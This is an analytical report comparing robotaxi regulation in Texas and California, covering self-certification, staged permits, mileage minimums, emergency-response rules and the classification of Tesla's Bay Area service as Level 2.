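3. If the company fails to do this, TxDMV decides to suspend, revoke, cancel or restrict the authorization.
4. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and TxDMV has 10 more to complete it. The penalty takes effect only once the decision is final.
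5. The company can then ask for a hearing at the State Office of Administrative Hearings. If the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back or the restriction ends.

The second step again relies on the company's word, though the company now has to give details. Under the fourth, a car that TxDMV considers dangerous can keep its authorization through the repair period and for up to 20 days after the decision. The automatic reinstatement puts the risk of delay on the public, since a car could return to service before a judge has looked at the evidence, just because the hearing calendar is full.

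TxDMV also reads the statute as letting it regulate individual vehicles, not the fleet as a unit. That works well for a car with worn brakes but is awkward for a software fault shared by hundreds of cars, although TxDMV could presumably name all of them in its notice.

The agency's one quicker power is to demand that a company provide up-to-date copies of its statements within five days, which it says it may do when it suspects a safety problem. If the company doesn't reply, TxDMV's *Adjudicative Practice and Procedure* (2025) lets the agency suspend the authorization by email with immediate effect, but the agency must promptly lift the suspension once the documents arrive. The power is therefore useful for getting documents from an unresponsive company, but much less useful against one that answers promptly and keeps its cars on the road.

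Anyone can now report a car to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles through an online system that the agency announced in *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). But the agency warns on its website that it is unlikely to act unless someone risks serious injury or death, and much of what annoys people about robotaxis will fall below that threshold. A robotaxi that stops in an intersection and holds up traffic would probably be a matter for the police. One that blocks an ambulance is a harder case, because the delay could well kill someone even if the car touches nobody.

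### Limits on what cities can do

Texas cities deal with most of the practical problems robotaxis cause, such as stalled cars that get in firefighters' way, but have almost no power over the companies. The 2017 law barred cities and state agencies from imposing any "franchise or other regulation" on automated vehicles. SB 2807 kept that ban for cities but lets state agencies regulate as long as they don't discriminate against automated vehicles. The ride-hailing law also bars cities from taxing ride-hailing companies, requiring permits or setting conditions for entry.

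A few local powers remain. Airports can set rules for ride-hailing companies and charge them reasonable fees. A city can enforce traffic laws that apply to every car, so an Austin police officer can ticket a robotaxi for running a red light. But the city can't require the robotaxi's owner to train the fire department before the service opens.

In the spring of 2025, about a month before the Austin launch, Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had held introductory meetings with city departments but had not trained emergency crews or specified the cars' level of automation. The fire department was still waiting for Tesla's guide for first responders. Austin could ask for the training and information but could not require them before the launch.

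The city tried again when TxDMV wrote its rules that summer. It asked for classroom and hands-on training for emergency crews before a company deploys its cars, and for local fire and police departments to get the emergency plans companies file with the state. It wanted a 24-hour emergency contact so it could keep robotaxis out of an area during a crisis. It also asked for a sticker on each car with a code linking to the emergency plan, and for clear rules on what companies must report to cities about crashes, routes and fleet size. TxDMV rejected all of these requests as outside its authority.

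These answers were probably legally correct. SB 2807 lists what an applicant must provide, and an agency can't simply add to the list. The legislature decided to leave out training and local reporting.

Austin did win one change. It asked whether companies had to notify the state each time they added a car, and TxDMV amended its rule to make clear that they did. The amendment makes the public register of Tesla's and Waymo's fleets more useful, although companies have 30 days to report an addition.

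Complaints from emergency crews may have had some influence on the new system as a whole. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), from EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, linked the rules to cases in which robotaxis had blocked first responders. The plans should help a firefighter who has to move a stalled car, but they are less likely to prevent the car from stalling.

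### The arguments over self-certification

The case for the Texas approach has changed little since 2017. According to the House Research Organization, supporters of SB 2205 wanted clear rules that would not hold back the technology. They argued that manufacturers had a strong incentive to exceed the safety standards because customers would avoid a car with a bad reputation. General Motors and Waymo testified for the bill, and no one testified against it.

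The objections on record that year were about overregulation and insurance, not testing. One group of opponents thought that even SB 2205 regulated too much and that Texas should leave the matter to the market. Others wanted higher insurance limits, because a small company that fitted self-driving equipment to existing cars might be unable to pay for the damage they caused. The 2025 insurance rules for robotaxis partly address that concern, though it was about small companies rather than ones like Tesla.

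A single set of state rules is also practical, because a taxi that crosses from one Dallas suburb into another would otherwise have to follow both suburbs' rules. Texas Policy Research, a policy group that analyzed the parallel 2025 bill, described the bill's limits on local rules as a way to streamline oversight.

Some supporters add that caution can also cause harm. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who said at a hearing in February 2026 that the data "increasingly shows advanced autonomous vehicles reduce crashes". If he is right, making a good system wait for a permit leaves more of the driving to people, who crash more often. A driving test might also reveal little about a robotaxi. Passing one shows that a person has some general competence, but a company can replace a robotaxi's software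 the week after it passes.

These arguments are stronger against requiring a one-off test than against requiring evidence. Texas could have required companies to submit their crash histories, as Dallas suggested, without making them take a test or wait long for a permit. Even if the best automated systems are safer than people, a particular company's system may not be. TxDMV issues the same authorization, based on the same six statements, to a company with millions of driverless miles and to one with none.

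Companies have an incentive to protect their reputations, which works best when outsiders can see how they are doing. SB 2807 made fleet sizes public but left crash records out of the application.

Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to a poll reported by Ardary (2026) in *Poll*. TxDMV has set up a committee to advise it on regulating automated vehicles and protecting their customers, according to its *Adoption of Revision to Subchapter D. Advisory Committees* (2026). The committee can recommend changes, but TxDMV can't require a crash history or a driving test without new legislation. California already requires companies to supply evidence before they can remove the driver.

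## California: permits earned in stages

A robotaxi company in California must earn permits in stages from two state agencies. The DMV's permits cover testing with a safety driver, then testing without one, and finally operation outside a test program. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has four passenger programs that roughly follow those stages. A company can offer free rides fairly early, but it can charge for a driverless ride only with the top permit from both agencies.

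On 28 April 2026, the DMV adopted new rules (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026) that include some of California's best-known requirements, such as the 50,000-mile minimum. These requirements did not apply in January 2026, when Tesla gave its first unmonitored rides in Austin.

### The DMV's three permits

| DMV permit | Who must be in the car | May the public ride? | Fares |
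|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A safety driver, in the driver's seat | Yes | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | Yes | No |
| Deployment | Nobody, if the system is Level 4 or 5 | Yes | Yes, with a CPUC permit |

A company starts with a permit to test with a driver. The permit costs $3,600 for up to ten cars and twenty test drivers and lasts two years, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Tester (AVT) Program Manufacturer's Testing Permit Application Guide*. The applicant must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and must identify every car and test driver. Each driver must have held a valid license for three years with a nearly clean record, and must have no drunk-driving convictions in the past ten years.

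The safety driver must sit in the driver's seat, which the new rules define as a position from which a person can drive. A front passenger seat with a way to stop the car would not normally qualify. Tesla's first Austin robotaxis had a monitor in that seat, so they would have needed a driverless testing permit in San Francisco. Tesla also could not have charged its $4.20 fare there, because California bars companies from charging for rides in test cars.

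To test without a driver, the company must certify that its system is Level 4 or 5 and specify its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. It must notify local authorities in writing of the roads it will use, the days and hours of testing, and the number of cars, but they can't veto the testing. The company must also keep a communication link to each car and give police and fire departments a plan for dealing with the cars.

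A deployment permit covers everything outside a test program, including selling automated cars to the public. The company certifies that it has tested the cars and is satisfied they are safe, and the DMV must also be satisfied. The permit does not expire.

### The rules before and after April 2026

| | In January 2026 | Since 28 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before driverless testing | Tests under controlled conditions, with no minimum mileage | Also 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver |
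| Before driverless deployment | No minimum mileage | 50,000 more autonomous miles, without a driver |
| Safety case | Only a copy of a safety assessment, if the company had published one | Required for all three permits |
| Regular reports on testing | Once a year | Monthly |
| Penalties short of suspension | None in the testing rules | Limits on fleet size, area, roads and hours |

California's first testing rules, for cars with a driver, took effect in September 2014. The rules for driverless testing and public use followed on 2 April 2018, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The 2018 text of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* has no minimum mileage. It required a company to first test its cars under controlled conditions that resembled the intended roads as closely as practicable, and to reasonably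 conclude that they were safe there. Covington, a law firm that advises manufacturers, also says the 2026 rules created the mileage minimums.

The 2018 rules did not require a company to have a permit for testing with a driver before it could test without one, so in theory a company could have applied in January 2026 to test driverless cars without having logged any miles on California roads. The DMV could still have refused if it considered the testing an unreasonable risk to the public.

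The 2026 version of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to complete the stages in order. A company needs 50,000 autonomous miles with a safety driver before it can apply for driverless testing, and must keep its original permit while it tests without a driver. The DMV's companion rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require another 50,000 miles before deployment. For a robotaxi with no driver, the company must log those miles under its driverless testing permit. California will be the only state to require a specific number of test miles, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

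The safety case is probably the more demanding of the new requirements. It must cover 14 areas, including cybersecurity, maintenance, and crash investigations. For driverless cars, it must also give the average and maximum delay on the link to remote staff. Tesla did not disclose these delays when Senator Markey asked. The DMV's application guide suggests that companies trace each safety claim from the hazard to the test result, and explain who decides that a car is ready and on what evidence.

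California still relies heavily on the company's own account. The company collects the data, writes the safety case and certifies most of the other requirements, and the rules do not require a DMV examiner to ride in the car. But the company has to supply far more information than it would in Texas, and the DMV can consult outside experts and ask for more. Unlike TxDMV, the DMV can also reject a complete application, because it approves a deployment only if the testing satisfies it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk".

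Covington points out that the rules do not define that phrase. Companies can fairly complain that they therefore cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough. Manufacturers also objected that the DMV defined a safety case more broadly than the industry usually does, but the agency kept its definition.

The new reports are more frequent and more specific. Under the 2018 rules, companies sent in an annual count of disengagements, the occasions when the software handed over or the test driver took over for safety reasons. Since late August 2026, companies that test have had to report every month on:

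- the miles each car drove autonomously;
- system failures that made the test driver take over;
- driverless cars that got stuck in a traffic lane and needed a person to drive or retrieve them; and
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

After deployment, a company reports miles and stuck cars every quarter and stops reporting hard braking. The DMV therefore gets the most detailed information while a fleet is small.

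Companies also need DMV approval for seven kinds of change to a driverless service, including a new area, a new type of road, different operating hours, a new vehicle model, and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. Each application requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case, while Texas has no such requirement.

A new software version is not among the seven changes, so a company could replace much of the code that drives the car without a new permit. It would need approval, however, to start operating an hour earlier. The DMV would learn of a bad update's effects only afterward, from the company's reports or from complaints.

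The rules may change again. The California Teamsters, a union, threatened to sue over them, and the SELF DRIVE Act would override much of the system if Congress passed it.

### How long 50,000 miles takes

A small fleet can log the miles quickly. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in 25 days, and could complete the driverless miles in another 25. Five cars would need 100 days for each stage.

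A company must log these miles in autonomous mode, under a California permit, and throughout the area and conditions in which it wants to operate. Truck makers have a higher minimum of 500,000 miles per stage, but can count up to 400,000 from other states. The rules for ordinary cars have no such allowance, so Tesla's driverless miles in Austin would apparently not count.

The reviews are likely to take longer than the driving. For a testing permit, the DMV has 10 business days to tell the company whether all the documents have arrived. It then reviews their substance, with no deadline in the rules. The steps for a deployment permit are:

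1. The DMV has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to say whether the application is complete.
2. Once it is complete, the agency has another 30 business days to send a list of anything that needs correcting.
3. The company can correct and resubmit the application, but an application that still lacks approval a year after the company first submitted it expires.
4. For a car that needs no driver, the DMV must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application.

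The first two steps take about 12 weeks if the DMV uses all the time it is allowed, compared with seven weeks of driving to meet both mileage minimums. The CPUC's review takes additional time.

The slowest part, though, is usually building a system that works without a driver. For a company with mature software, the 50,000-mile minimum adds a few weeks. A company whose safety driver still has to step in regularly will have little use for a driverless permit. The minimum is also far too short a distance to measure how often a car causes a serious crash.

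### The CPUC's four programs

To carry passengers, a company also needs a charter-party carrier (TCP) permit from the CPUC, which limousine companies also hold for prearranged rides. It then joins one or more of the agency's four programs for autonomous vehicles. The CPUC calls a car with a safety driver "drivered."

| CPUC program | DMV permit it builds on | Fares | Main filing |
|---|---|---|---|
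| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | No | A statement that the cars have had 30 days on California roads |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | No | The same, plus notice of any change to the operating area or conditions |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Yes | The 30-day statement |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | Yes | Also a passenger safety plan and a map, for a vote by the commissioners |

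The CPUC created the two pilots in 2018 and the two deployment programs in 2020, according to commissioner Matthew Baker's history of the programs in *Track 1A Decision* (2026). The 30-day statement is meant to ensure that a new fleet has some experience in the state before it carries the public.

Driverless deployment is the hardest of the four to enter. The company submits an "advice letter" to the CPUC with its passenger safety plan and a map of the area the DMV has approved. CPUC staff review the letter and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it. To expand, the company submits another advice letter and an updated plan. Because this step is separate from the DMV's approval, the two agencies can finish at very different times, as they did with Waymo's Bay Area expansion.

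Some of this overlap is hard to defend. The DMV has already reviewed the roads and the weather by the time the CPUC looks at an expansion. The CPUC is concerned with the passengers and the company's fitness to carry them. A passenger alone in a driverless car may need help that a DMV engineer would not think about, but that doesn't obviously require a second full review for each new suburb.

Baker's document, dated 4 September 2026, is a proposal to simplify parts of the system. It would:

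- let CPUC staff restore a suspended permit in most cases, once the DMV has restored its own;
- allow driverless pilot cars to serve airports that agree to it; and
- publish the operating areas of companies in the driverless pilot, as the CPUC already does for driverless deployment.

Tesla opposed mandatory publication, arguing that the information includes trade secrets. The commissioners could vote on the proposal as early as 8 October 2026, and it has no legal effect unless they approve it. The DMV's April rules did not change the CPUC's requirements.

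### How Waymo and Nuro moved through the permits

Waymo has completed every stage. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company had logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo in all four programs. Reuters may have reached seven by adding the DMV's three permits to these four.

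The CPUC voted on 10 August 2023 to authorize Waymo's driverless service, and the decision has since survived a legal challenge. By the time of the vote, Waymo, the most experienced company, had driven at least 13 million miles in testing, 130 times the 100,000 that the new rules require in total.

Waymo's nine years are a poor guide to how long the process takes now, because most of the permits did not exist when the company began. California had no driverless testing permit until April 2018, and the CPUC had no program for paid rides in autonomous cars until November 2020. A newcomer can apply under existing rules, though it still has to develop the technology.

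Nuro, Lucid and Uber, which are planning a joint service, offer a more recent comparison. Nuro supplies the driving system, Lucid builds the car (an electric SUV called the Gravity), and Uber provides the app. Kothari reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* that Nuro received a DMV permit for driverless testing of the Gravity in April 2026. The permit allows testing in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 mph, including in light rain and light to moderate fog.

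In May, Nuro announced that the CPUC had also allowed it to carry passengers, provided the rides were free and a safety driver was on board. Nuro could test empty cars but still needed a safety driver when carrying passengers, because it was further along with one agency than with the other.

The partners announced on 24 November that driverless tests had begun in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* that employees would be among the first riders and that the companies planned to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027. To charge for driverless rides in the Gravity, they need the DMV's permission to deploy it and the CPUC's driverless deployment permit. They could offer free rides sooner, through the driverless pilot.

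About seven months passed between the DMV permit and the announcement that driverless testing had started. The companies already had permission to test without a driver during that time, but they may have wanted more testing first or needed time to prepare the vehicles. Either way, a company can get a California permit well before it is ready to use it.

### A car with no steering wheel

Under the April rules, a company must now test with a safety driver before it can test without one. This creates a problem for cars like Zoox's, which have no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use.

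The wording leaves two ways around this. First, the rules require 50,000 miles from the manufacturer but do not specify that they must come from the model it wants to run without a driver. Zoox has long tested its software in converted Toyota Highlanders, which have ordinary controls and a person at the wheel. On this reading, Tesla could use a Model Y to earn the miles for a Cybercab.

The other way is to fit temporary controls. The rules define a driver's seat as any "sitting or standing position" inside the car from which a person can drive, and do not mention a steering wheel. A joystick might be enough if the safety driver could use it to take over immediately.

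The DMV could require further evidence before accepting either approach. Software that works well in a Highlander may brake or turn differently in a vehicle of another size and weight. In its safety case, the company has to explain how it fitted the system to the vehicle, and the DMV can request anything else it needs to judge the car's safety.

To deploy a car without manual controls in California, a company must also certify that it meets every applicable federal safety standard or show that NHTSA has granted an exemption. Zoox has an exemption, while Tesla relies on its own certification of the Cybercab. If NHTSA's audit found that certification invalid, Tesla would need an exemption or a redesign before it could deploy the car in California, however many test miles it had.

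A smaller problem was that the CPUC's rules for ordinary carriers require a 19-point inspection that covers windshield wipers, rearview mirrors, the speedometer and front-seat adjustment, none of which Zoox's vehicle has. The CPUC gave Zoox exemptions for its pilot service. Under Baker's proposal, carriers would not need such exemptions for equipment that state and federal law do not require the car to have.

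### Notices, limits and suspension

Since 1 July 2026, California police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because the driving seemed dangerous. The DMV can then demand the car's video and sensor data.

The DMV's rules attach no fine to a notice, but the notice reaches the agency that can take the permit away. For a company with a large robotaxi fleet, a notice is probably a more serious threat than a Texas ticket, which costs money but does not automatically reach the agency that authorized the car.

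The new rules also give emergency crews much of what Austin asked for and did not get. A company with driverless cars must train local police and fire crews and staff a phone line to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. If officials tell it to keep its cars out of an area, it must send that instruction to the fleet within two minutes.

When the DMV thinks a service has become unsafe, it can now impose limits short of suspension. It can reduce the number of cars, close certain areas or roads to them, shorten their hours, keep them off the road in bad weather, or require a safety driver again. The company can have a limit lifted by showing that it has dealt with the problem. Under the 2018 testing rules, the DMV's formal choices were to suspend or revoke the permit, which may have been too drastic for a fault that appeared on only one type of road.

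The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. But it can suspend either immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days for a deployment permit, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. In Texas, by contrast, a late hearing automatically ends the suspension.

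Getting a suspended testing permit back still depends partly on the company's own account. The 2018 rules required the DMV to verify that the company had taken appropriate action before testing could resume. The 2026 testing rules require only that the company has "described how the deficiencies" were addressed. The DMV may well check that description, but the new wording is weaker than the old.

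A DMV suspension also stops the passenger service, because it automatically suspends the company's CPUC authorization. This happened to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The CPUC authorized Cruise's driverless service on the same day as Waymo's in August 2023, and the DMV suspended Cruise's permits that October. The CPUC lists three Cruise permits, all as suspended.

In December 2016, Uber began running autonomous cars in San Francisco without a permit, and the DMV ordered them off the road about a week later, Maxwell reported.

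All of these powers apply only if the car is legally an autonomous vehicle, which in California means it has a Level 3, 4 or 5 system. A car with a Level 2 system needs none of the DMV's three permits. The DMV does not have to accept the company's own label. Under the April rules, it can use any relevant information to decide whether a system is Level 3 or higher, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage.

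## Why the San Francisco-area service counts as a chauffeured car

Tesla's Bay Area cars don't operate under California's autonomous vehicle permits because Tesla tells the state that they run on FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 driver-assistance system. The person at the wheel is legally the driver, and Tesla needs only the kind of permit a limousine company holds. It can therefore charge fares and has to report far less than Waymo. But the miles its cars drive with passengers don't count toward a driverless permit.

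### The charter-party permit

Dnistran (2025) reported in *Tesla Gets Ride-Hailing Permit In California, But It's Not What You Think* that Tesla applied for a charter-party carrier (TCP) permit in November 2024. Musk told investors that by then the company was driving employees around the Bay Area in cars they ordered through a Tesla app, with a safety driver at the wheel. The CPUC approved the permit in March 2025. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla Approved to Offer Passenger Rides in California*, the permit allowed Tesla to start with prearranged rides for employees in company-owned cars and to carry the public later.

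The wider service began that July. Tesla (2025) told the CPUC that it had completed more than 40,000 rides in California by 31 October, or an average of at least 325 a day.

A charter-party carrier hires out a vehicle for the exclusive use of one person or group. The CPUC's *Charter Party Carriers* gives a wedding limousine and a bus to a sporting event as examples. Customers must arrange the ride in advance, which Tesla's riders do in its app. As Baker explains in his proposal, the carrier must own or lease its cars, register them commercially, list them with the CPUC and renew its permit every three years.

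Uber and Lyft hold a different permit, for companies that connect passengers with drivers who use their own cars. Tesla's charter permit doesn't cover that kind of service. Tesla has asked the CPUC to change its rules so that one operator could run both its own automated cars and cars that belong to private owners.

The permit does not stop a chauffeur from using driver assistance. *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules Regarding Autonomous Vehicle*, the CPUC's order on passenger service, notes that the agency's rules do not prohibit Level 2 systems in hired cars or specify how drivers should use them. But the permit does not allow Tesla to offer autonomous rides, with or without a person in the front. Tesla (2026) acknowledged this in January, telling the CPUC that it "does not currently possess the requisite permits" for them.

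Dnistran called the charter permit the first step toward driverless taxis in California, but Tesla could not add autonomous rides to that permit. According to the CPUC's *Drivered AV Application Packet*, a company needs a separate charter-party authority for each of the pilot programs.

### How the CPUC classifies the service

On 24 March 2026, Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director for consumer policy, transportation and enforcement, appeared on the podcast Driverless Digest. When the host mentioned paying for a Tesla "robotaxi" ride in San Francisco, she objected that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," as quoted in Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’*.

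Tsen explained that California treats a vehicle as autonomous only at Level 3 or above, and Tesla's system is Level 2. She said of the person in the driver's seat, "that is the driver. That is not a safety driver." She compared the service to an Uber ride in which the driver happens to use FSD (Supervised).

Tesla has itself blurred the distinction between a chauffeur, who drives the car, and a safety driver, who supervises a test. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, Tesla told the CPUC in January that every ride had "a safety driver in the driver's seat", and its app's terms describe California rides as "conducted with a safety driver using FSD (Supervised)".

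Tsen said she understood that Tesla had no DMV permit either, but the DMV lists the company as holding a permit for testing with a driver. The mistake doesn't affect her conclusion, because that permit covers tests of autonomous vehicles, and Tesla says its passenger rides use a Level 2 system.

### Level 2 in San Francisco, Level 4 in Austin

In comments dated 13 February 2026, Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that it had operated "an autonomous rideshare service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025" and described its California cars as Level 2. Three months later, it in effect certified its first cars in Texas as Level 4. The cars in both places were Model Ys running closely related software.

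In these comments, Tesla applied the Level 2 label only to its California service. For Austin it mentioned remote operators, some of whom work in the Bay Area as a backup for the Texas cars. Electrek and EVXL appear to have misread the comments when they reported that Tesla had admitted to relying on drivers inside the cars in Austin as well as the Bay Area.

Tesla's two descriptions can both be true, because a system's automation level depends on the job its maker gives the human. Tesla told the CPUC in October 2025 that drivers using FSD (Supervised) cannot rely on the system to alert them to every danger. If a driver doesn't seem attentive enough, the software turns off for the rest of the drive. This makes sense only if someone in the driver's seat can take over, so a car without a driver needs another way to deal with trouble.

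The customers' version of the software and the more advanced one that Musk says the Austin cars run could share most of their code and still differ in this respect. Tesla could also trust its software to drive with no one watching in parts of Austin, where it has prepared for the streets, before it does in San Francisco.

Two systems could drive equally well and still have different automation levels. Suppose a system made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. It might be an excellent Level 2 system with an attentive driver to correct it, but it would be an alarming robotaxi with nobody in the car, since a fleet that drove 100,000 miles a day would make ten such mistakes daily.

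During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. Waymo had designed them to ask remote staff for confirmation before crossing an intersection with dead traffic lights, and more requests came in than the staff could handle. Tesla reported that it completed all its rides that day and credited FSD (Supervised), which treats dead lights as a four-way stop. It also said its drivers could override the software at any time, but did not say how often they had. Each Tesla had a driver who could make the decision that Waymo's cars had to wait for, so it is hard to tell from that day's results which software was better.

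This explanation has a limit, because software designed for Level 4 stays at that level even when a person supervises it. If Tesla were running its Austin software in the Bay Area with a chauffeur supervising, the chauffeur would be a safety driver, and Tesla would need to carry those passengers under the autonomous vehicle programs. Whether the Level 2 label is right therefore depends on what Tesla designed the Bay Area version to do.

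California's legal test is slightly different and may cause Tesla more difficulty. The state's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes driver-assistance systems that are not *capable* of driving "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Tesla quoted this passage to the CPUC in its defense. But the longer its cars drive in Austin with nobody in them, the harder it becomes to argue that closely related software can't drive without human monitoring. Tesla could reply that the Bay Area version is different, or that driving unsupervised in Austin doesn't prove the software can do so in San Francisco. Outsiders can't easily check either answer, because Tesla has published little about how the versions differ.

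The DMV doesn't have to accept a company's own label, so it could check Tesla's, and Tesla's statements to Texas might count as evidence. There is no sign that the DMV has used this power against the Bay Area service.

### Whether the classification is a loophole

Electrek says the service operates in a "regulatory blind spot", where Tesla collects fares under the Robotaxi name without the duties of a robotaxi company. Whether the service counts as a chauffeured car or a robotaxi considerably affects what Tesla can do with the same car and the same person in the driver's seat.

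| | Level 2 chauffeured service | Test of a Level 4 system with a safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | None | Testing with a driver |
| CPUC permission | Charter-party permit | Charter-party permit and the drivered pilot |
| Fares | Yes | No |
| Regular trip data for the CPUC | No | Yes |
| Miles count toward the DMV's minimum | No | Yes, in autonomous mode |

Tesla's service counts as a chauffeured car because its vehicles are Level 2, not because Tesla refused to apply for a permit. According to the CPUC's rulemaking order, Level 2 vehicles are "not eligible for or required to seek" an autonomous vehicle permit from the DMV. The same rule applies to an Uber driver who drives a Tesla or uses Ford's BlueCruise. Lyft has told the CPUC that such cars should stay outside the autonomous vehicle programs, and Tesla expressed "strong agreement".

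Tsen's Uber comparison is legally sound, but unlike an Uber driver who buys a Tesla, the company writes the software and is trying to develop a driverless taxi. It also owns the cars, trains the drivers and plans to replace them. The critics can reasonably argue that such a fleet deserves closer attention than a private car with the same equipment. But that is mostly an argument for changing the rules, unless someone can show that the Bay Area software is a Level 4 system.

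### Test miles that don't count

Tesla's first 40,000 Bay Area rides, completed by the end of October 2025, would add up to 50,000 miles with passengers aboard if they averaged a mile and a quarter each. That is as many miles as California now requires before driverless testing. Tesla says almost all of those rides used FSD (Supervised) at some point.

None of those miles qualify, because a car with a Level 2 system is not legally an autonomous vehicle, no matter how well the software drives or how rarely the chauffeur touches the wheel.

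The classification matters because miles driven under a testing permit come with a record of the failures that made the test driver take over. A chauffeur can switch FSD (Supervised) off before a difficult intersection and back on afterward, and Tesla doesn't have to tell the DMV. Without those records, 50,000 smooth miles could be due to either the software or the chauffeurs.

Tesla could make future miles count by using its DMV permit to test a system it describes as Level 3 or higher. It would have to report on the tests and let any passengers ride free, so it would give up income from those cars during testing.

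### Who is responsible for a crash

If a Tesla ran a red light in San Francisco, the chauffeur would get the ticket, even if FSD (Supervised) was steering, whereas in Austin the ticket for an unmonitored Tesla goes to the company. In its October 2025 comments, Tesla wrote that at Level 2 the driver "remains fully responsible for the driving task".

Even so, the chauffeur might not have to pay for a serious crash. A company is normally liable for the negligence of employees who drive for it, and an injured passenger could also claim that the software was defective. Tesla might then argue that the chauffeur should have intervened, but it trains its chauffeurs itself, in what it calls "rigorous classroom and behind-the-wheel training", followed by routine audits.

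The CPUC asked companies whether hired cars with Level 2 systems should carry extra insurance. Tesla said no, arguing that nobody had shown these cars posed a greater risk and that higher premiums would raise fares. It cited insurance-industry studies that linked driver-assistance features to fewer crashes and claims. But the studies covered five simpler features, including automatic emergency braking and blind-spot detection. None of the five steers a car across a city, so the studies provide little evidence about FSD (Supervised).

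### The reporting gap

Companies in the CPUC's autonomous vehicle programs supply detailed data about their trips, which the agency publishes every quarter. In its November 2025 reply to other companies, Tesla (2025) listed what a participant in the deployment programs must report, including:

- the time and location of trips;
- miles traveled;
- each vehicle's identification number and wheelchair accessibility; and
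- the date, time and place of each incident, with the type of collision and any citation.

The CPUC also collects data on "stoppage events", in which a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote intervention. Tsen confirmed that Tesla is "not subject to" the program's reporting requirements.

Waymo asked the CPUC to extend the quarterly reports to companies that carry passengers with Level 2 systems. Tesla objected that this would confuse two different technologies and give the agency "voluminous data of little value". It said the CPUC could request information about a particular trip and consult NHTSA about serious crashes. It also warned that the paperwork might discourage companies from using a technology that saves lives.

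By the end of October 2025, Tesla had filed three crash reports with NHTSA for its California service. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist. In the other two, another vehicle hit a slowing Tesla from behind. Tesla concluded that its software was not at fault in any of the crashes, which is plausible from these descriptions.

However, crash reports don't include uneventful trips, so nobody outside Tesla can use them to work out how often its chauffeured cars crash per mile. Tesla told the CPUC that a driver is seven times less likely to have an accident with FSD (Supervised) engaged. If that is true, the quarterly data should help Tesla's case, as Electrek points out. This is the strongest answer to Tesla's claim that the data would be of little value.

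Waymo's reports would cover miles and crashes, but the CPUC's list does not include how often a chauffeur had to correct the software, which is what one would most want to know about a company hoping to remove the chauffeur. The stoppage data also have flaws. Waymo told the CPUC that when remote staff help a stopped car, an expert has to review the incident to tell whether the car needed the help.

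Waymo, too, is sometimes reluctant to publish its data. At a CPUC conference in January 2026, it claimed confidentiality for its stoppage figures from the power cut, and only later decided to release them. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Waymo would like Tesla to face the same paperwork and Tesla would like to avoid it.

The dispute is part of a rulemaking that the CPUC (2025) opened on 28 August 2025, a few weeks after the Bay Area service began. The agency asked whether companies should have to train drivers to use Level 2 systems, inform passengers about them and get passengers' consent. Tesla accepts training and advance notice, but wants each company to decide the details.

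Tesla opposes requiring passengers' consent before a driver uses a Level 2 system. It argues that waiting for approval would conflict with the SAE standard, under which the driver decides when to engage the system. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a passenger could consent before the trip and leave the driver to decide when to turn it on. Tesla already says that its drivers should respect a request at the start of a ride to drive manually. It makes a better practical objection that consent could be hard to obtain from some passengers with disabilities or limited English.

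### The DMV's case against "Autopilot"

When Tesla launched the Bay Area service in July 2025, it was defending its product names before an administrative law judge. The DMV had accused the company of advertising its cars as if they could drive themselves. The case concerned the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla had used on its website since May 2021. Tesla had also written there that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

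The judge sided with the DMV in November. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days.

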